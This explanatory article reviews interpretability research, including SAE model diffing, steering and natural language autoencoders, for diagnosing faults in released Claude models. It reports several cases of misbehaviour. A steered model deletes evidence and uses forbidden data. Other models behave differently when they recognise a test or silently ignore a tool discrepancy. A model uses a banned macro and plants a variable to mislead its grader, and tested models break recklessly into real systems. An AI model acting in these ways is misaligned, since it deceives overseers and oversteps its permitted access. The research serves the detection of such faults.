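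Comparing internals needs more care after the repair. If the training penalised or blocked a latent, a low reading on that latent is no longer good evidence that the repair worked. It makes sense to rank all the latents again between the repaired model and the version before the fault, and to use a dictionary trained from another seed or a new probe trained on the repaired model. Bhalla and colleagues trained for a refusal direction and also measured its effect on behaviour, which is how they found that it had weakened.

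Training results also vary by chance. In Conmy's experiment, three runs with the same data produced blackmail rates from 21% to 31%, so a drop of a few points after one retraining could be due to chance. A fair test of a data fix repeats the training with several seeds and compares the results with those from removing or rewriting the same number of random examples.

Finally, developers can adapt the relearning test for unlearned knowledge to check a repaired fault. They train a copy of the repaired model and a copy of the version from before the fault on a few of the original bad examples. If the fault appears much faster in the repaired model, the fix probably only suppressed it.

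## What developers have diagnosed in released models

Researchers planted most of the faults in the studies so far, so they knew what a tool should find. The developer of a released model does not know this in advance and can check a diagnosis only indirectly, by intervening on the model, changing the prompts or searching the training data. Much less evidence has been published about released models, and most of it comes from Anthropic, which describes its pre-release testing in documents called system cards.

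### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic ran it through scenarios designed to elicit misconduct. In one, the model reads company emails showing that a compliance scan is about to expose its wrongdoing, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. On 100 prompts of this kind, called synthetic honeypots, the model took no misaligned action. But more than 80% of its answers included a remark that the situation looked like a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It makes a good score hard to interpret, because the model might behave worse when it doesn't identify the situation as a test.

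Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes an investigation that used model diffing. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version saved partway through post-training, and checked that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other saved versions. They then ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose between an early post-training version and the final model. The table gives the ranks of five latents on four sets of misalignment tests, with a dash where the latent was outside the top ten.

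| Latent | Honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 |

The first four latents suggest that the model increasingly represented these scenarios as artificial. The latent for fake content promotes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious", and the one for machine-generated text promotes "lorem", from the filler text "lorem ipsum". For the honeypots, the team measured activations only on the prompts, so the rise can't simply reflect the model's remarks about being tested. The roleplay latent fits this interpretation less well, and the team left it out of later experiments. As in other studies, many of the remaining top latents concerned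 formatting.

Some of the latents that fell point to a real improvement. One is most active on mystical-sounding and often harmful AI characters, and another on jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs. On a test of sycophancy, the latents that rose included several for factual explanation, and the model had become less sycophantic on other tests. OpenAI lacked a comparison like this for GPT-4o, although Anthropic already had a sycophancy test on which to run its comparison.

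The team also compared versions by their outputs, using a technique from Goodfire called logit diff amplification. A logit is the score a model gives a candidate token before converting scores to probabilities. If $\ell$ stands for these scores, the technique samples text from

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{final}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{final}} - \ell_{\text{earlier}})$$

which exaggerates whatever the final model does more often than the earlier one. Suppose that the next word could only be "test" or "task", and that the probability of "test" is 0.5% in the earlier model and 2% in the final one. With $\alpha = 1$, it rises to about 7.7%, so a rare behaviour appears in far fewer samples. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made the model mention tests more often, and often earlier in its answer. It also made the model blunter with users who had their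 facts wrong, which the team took as a sign that training against sycophancy could go too far.

### What suppressing the recognition did

The ranking fitted a trend already visible in the model's answers. To test whether the recognition affected behaviour, the team suppressed it by steering against 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE latents, including the first four in the table. The other four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the activations on two short prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

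Suppressing any of the 14 made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots. Some of them also led to misaligned actions.

| Test set | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misaligned, no steering | Misaligned, strongest suppression | Misaligned, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

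In the compliance scan scenario, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete the files, without mentioning a test. When the team suppressed a contrastive vector for being tested, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. Unexpressed evaluation awareness may therefore have influenced the refusal. Anthropic points out that the steering may instead have damaged the model's reasoning, since the steered model didn't discuss the deletion at all, as it usually does when it misbehaves without steering.

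As a control, the team steered with ten random SAE latents. These reduced mentions of tests less and produced no misaligned actions, so a strong disturbance alone doesn't explain the honeypot result. The random latents are a better control for the chosen SAE latents, which had the same length, than for the contrastive vectors, whose lengths varied. The research sabotage result is much weaker because that test had only 50 prompts. If steering made no difference, three misaligned answers would all come from the steered model about one time in eight.

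The effect also appeared in longer conversations run by an automated auditor. In one, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but with the latent for fake content suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. Across 50 such audits, suppression mostly made the model go along with harmful instructions. The model didn't pursue harmful goals unprompted, and no setting made it behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1.

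The team also looked for evidence that these latents influence the model's answers without steering. They sampled ten answers to each honeypot prompt from the early post-training version, because the final model mentioned a test too often to leave enough other answers for a reliable analysis. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the four latents were only slightly better than chance at predicting which would be misaligned, so they account for little of the variation between answers.

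Sonnet 4.5's perfect honeypot score thus depended partly on its recognising the tests. The 8–9% figure is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because steering a model away from suspicion differs from putting it in a convincing situation, and the team couldn't rule out that some of the directions also carry information about ethics. Nor does the result imply that the model was hiding bad intentions, since recognising a test might remind it of its principles. Suppression had a larger effect on the early version than on the final one, so training seems to have improved behaviour in other ways too. The comparison with Sonnet 4 is, if anything, unfavourable to Sonnet 4.5, because the team steered only the newer model.

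The finding changed how Anthropic interpreted Sonnet 4.5's scores. At the end of the card's interpretability section, Anthropic calls for more realistic tests and for similar audits before every major release, but not for any change to the model itself.

### Later models

Anthropic investigated evaluation awareness again for Claude Opus 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic suppressed it in Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, with contrastive vectors instead of SAE latents. The team subtracted the activations on a matched control prompt from those on a prompt stating that the model was being tested, then steered against the difference at increasing strength. The model showed almost no evaluation awareness on six of the nine alignment tests even before steering. On the other three, stronger steering steadily reduced it. Two well-chosen prompts may therefore be enough when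 a developer already knows which concept to suppress.

Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic reports only modest effects on behaviour so far and treats this as a trend to watch.

*White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the methods Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. Its latents included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradient attribution to find which latents had a causal effect, much as OpenAI did in its study of a model that wrongly validated users' beliefs. Google DeepMind traced blackmail and date confusion in Gemini models without an SAE, by swapping answers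 in the training data.

### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview also used a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few paragraphs of text instead of a list of latent strengths. Nobody has to label thousands of latents before reading the result.

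An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token, and writes a description. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description and tries to produce the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

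$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for lower reconstruction error. A description that omits something important about the activation should therefore receive a lower reward.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers produced garbled text even as the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers now begin by training both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, and they penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from this starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%.

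The two models could still have developed a private code within readable sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the text's ordinary meaning.

### Faults in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

The clearest diagnosis concerned early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, the user had mentioned vodka. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers also examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The descriptions mentioned that language long before the switch and almost never mentioned any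 other.

This pattern suggested that the model was looking for signs of the user's "real" native language. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. The finding is unusually convincing because the NLA led to a prediction that the researchers could check outside the model. They don't report how Anthropic then changed the data or whether the change removed the fault.

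Automated tests also showed Opus 4.6 ignoring surprising results from its tools. To investigate, researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. Words related to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive.

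The researchers then used SAE latents as a check by building an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how latents affect one another and the output. In the graph, a latent for numbers ending in 91, active while the model read the question, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, active on the calculator's result. The NLA was quicker for forming a hypothesis, but the graph could show which earlier computation produced the answer.

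During training, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros, which are shortcuts that expand into longer code. It used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had used none. The NLA's descriptions portrayed the variable as a way to mislead the grader, something the model hadn't stated in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents this as evidence that the model was reasoning about how to avoid detection. The variable is suspicious on its own, but the descriptions help distinguish a deliberate trick from a careless mistake.

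### Measuring awareness the model does not express

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to look for unspoken evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. For each conversation, they took activations at 50 random tokens of the model's answers and had a language model judge whether any of the 50 NLA descriptions referred to a test. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, both of which were about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of conversations on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model had never mentioned a test.

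These percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspected a test. The judge checks 50 descriptions per conversation, so if it wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, it would flag about 5% of conversations by mistake. The measure can also miss obvious cases, as on the blackmail test, where it found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant sentence.

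The measure works better for comparisons. Steering towards evaluation awareness raised it, and steering against evaluation awareness lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise. This could help with the problem that the Sonnet 4.5 study exposed, because a developer could use the measure to check whether a new test is more convincing than the old one.

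### An audit with a known answer

Because nobody knows what a released model represents, the researchers also tested NLAs on a model with a planted fault. They used the model from Samuel Marks and colleagues' auditing game, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they recommend doctors. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find out why the model behaved oddly.

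Agents with an NLA could find the cause without access to the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any setup. They revealed latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Earlier agents had succeeded with an SAE on this model, but only when the SAE's training text included the invented documents. This time the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA on general text, which is closer to the position of an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

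The comparison favors the NLA because it began as a copy of the faulty model and so already contained what that model had learned. An auditor could start an NLA from a copy of a real model, but would need the model's weights. The researchers also revised the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, and when they could search only the pretraining text, searching worked well without the NLA. An NLA trained at a later layer described particular biases but never the general idea behind them.

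### When a fluent description is wrong

NLA descriptions often contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Readers can easily catch this kind of error by checking the text, but they couldn't check a false statement about the model's intentions in the same way, and it would be just as fluent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some patterns that help distinguish true statements from false ones. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and true statements were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true statement also harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to test individual statements. More training didn't reduce the rate of false statements, and it made the writing worse.

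The verbaliser might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Because it is a full language model, it could turn a hint of Russian into a plausible story about a Russian user. An SAE's encoder is a simple calculation, so it is less able to add information, although a person or another model can still mislabel a latent. An NLA could also miss something an SAE would not, because a model may be unable to put some of its knowledge into words, such as the trigger for a backdoor.

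The computation required also limits where developers can use an NLA. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. The NLA then generates about 500 tokens of text to describe each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. The researchers consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Training a dictionary also takes a lot of computation, but running it on a token takes a single pass through its encoder.

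### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

The need to examine models' internals became more urgent when models caused harm outside the laboratory. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

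Suspecting a test seems to have made Sonnet 4.5 behave better, but in this case treating a real system as part of a test may have made the models behave worse. A transcript of commands may look the same whether or not the model believed its target was real, yet the two cases need different repairs. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations like this often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its context drove the decision. Anthropic's interpretability team put significant work into this investigation and a separate one into an attack on a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

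Replaying an incident with altered instructions provides another kind of evidence. When the institute replayed its case and told Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked as often as before. When questioned separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model therefore probably didn't attack only because it mistook the target for a fictional one. Internal evidence can indicate whether the model represented the target as real, or the act as harmful, at the moment it attacked, which its answer to a later question can't establish. Since nobody can check such an interpretation directly, it is most useful when a replay supports the same conclusion.

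### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned to practical problems by December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends testing every project on a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, and setting a time limit on open-ended exploration. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complex ones, which would include SAEs, only if these fail.

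The Sonnet 4.5 study was one of the team's reasons for the change. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the team announced the change, Neel Nanda cited the study as a case where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. That fairly describes the suppression experiments, where two short prompts could supply a useful direction. But the SAE showed which representations had grown during training, and one of its latents, for fake content, had some of the strongest effects in the longer audits.

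One commenter on the post objected to the change, arguing that it is almost impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful and giving Newton and Darwin as examples. The objection has some merit as an argument against judging all research by near-term tasks, but it is a weaker defence of SAEs, because a developer who needs to diagnose a model today has to choose whichever tool currently works best.

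Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift on 3 December 2026. For years its main aim had been to understand neural networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, but this had proved difficult, and the need for practical help had grown. The team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research on how models think and generalise. Besides the investigations, Lindsey cites the risk that models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

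Translating activations into text has proved more tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The Opus 4.6 work suggests that SAEs are useful for checking a hypothesis and tracing how the model computed an answer, a narrower role than Anthropic gave them in 2023. SAEs also take little enough compute to run on text that is too long for an NLA.

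OpenAI's routine monitoring relies on an even simpler tool, the activation probe. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system for monitoring OpenAI's internal traffic that uses probes as its first layer. A model then reviews activity, an agent investigates, and a further layer of automated investigation follows before humans respond. Probes suit the first layer because they take very little compute to run, but they can't reveal a new kind of fault. For measuring alignment more broadly, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing.

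### From diagnosis to repair

The published work on these models covers the early steps of the process much better than the later ones.

| Step | Case in a released model or an early version of one |
|---|---|
| Rank the latents that changed in training | Sonnet 4.5, with an SAE |
| Test their effect on behaviour | Sonnet 4.5, with SAE latents and contrastive vectors |
| Trace a fault to its training data | Opus 4.6, with an NLA |
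| Change the data or weights and show that the fault has gone | No published case using these tools |
| Examine the repaired model's internals again | No published case using these tools |

Developers reported the first two steps for one model and the third for another, so no one has publicly taken a single fault through the whole sequence. The language fault in Opus 4.6 came closest. Replacing the mismatched examples would be an obvious repair, and Anthropic may well have made it, but readers would need a published before-and-after comparison to know whether those examples were the whole cause.

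Bhalla and colleagues, who work outside the companies that released the models, went further with Olmo. They predicted a loss of refusals and then restored many of them, but they did this on copies they had trained themselves. To show that an SAE can help repair a commercial model, a developer could publish both the prediction and the repair for a fault found before release, along with a second attempt to diagnose the fault without the SAE.
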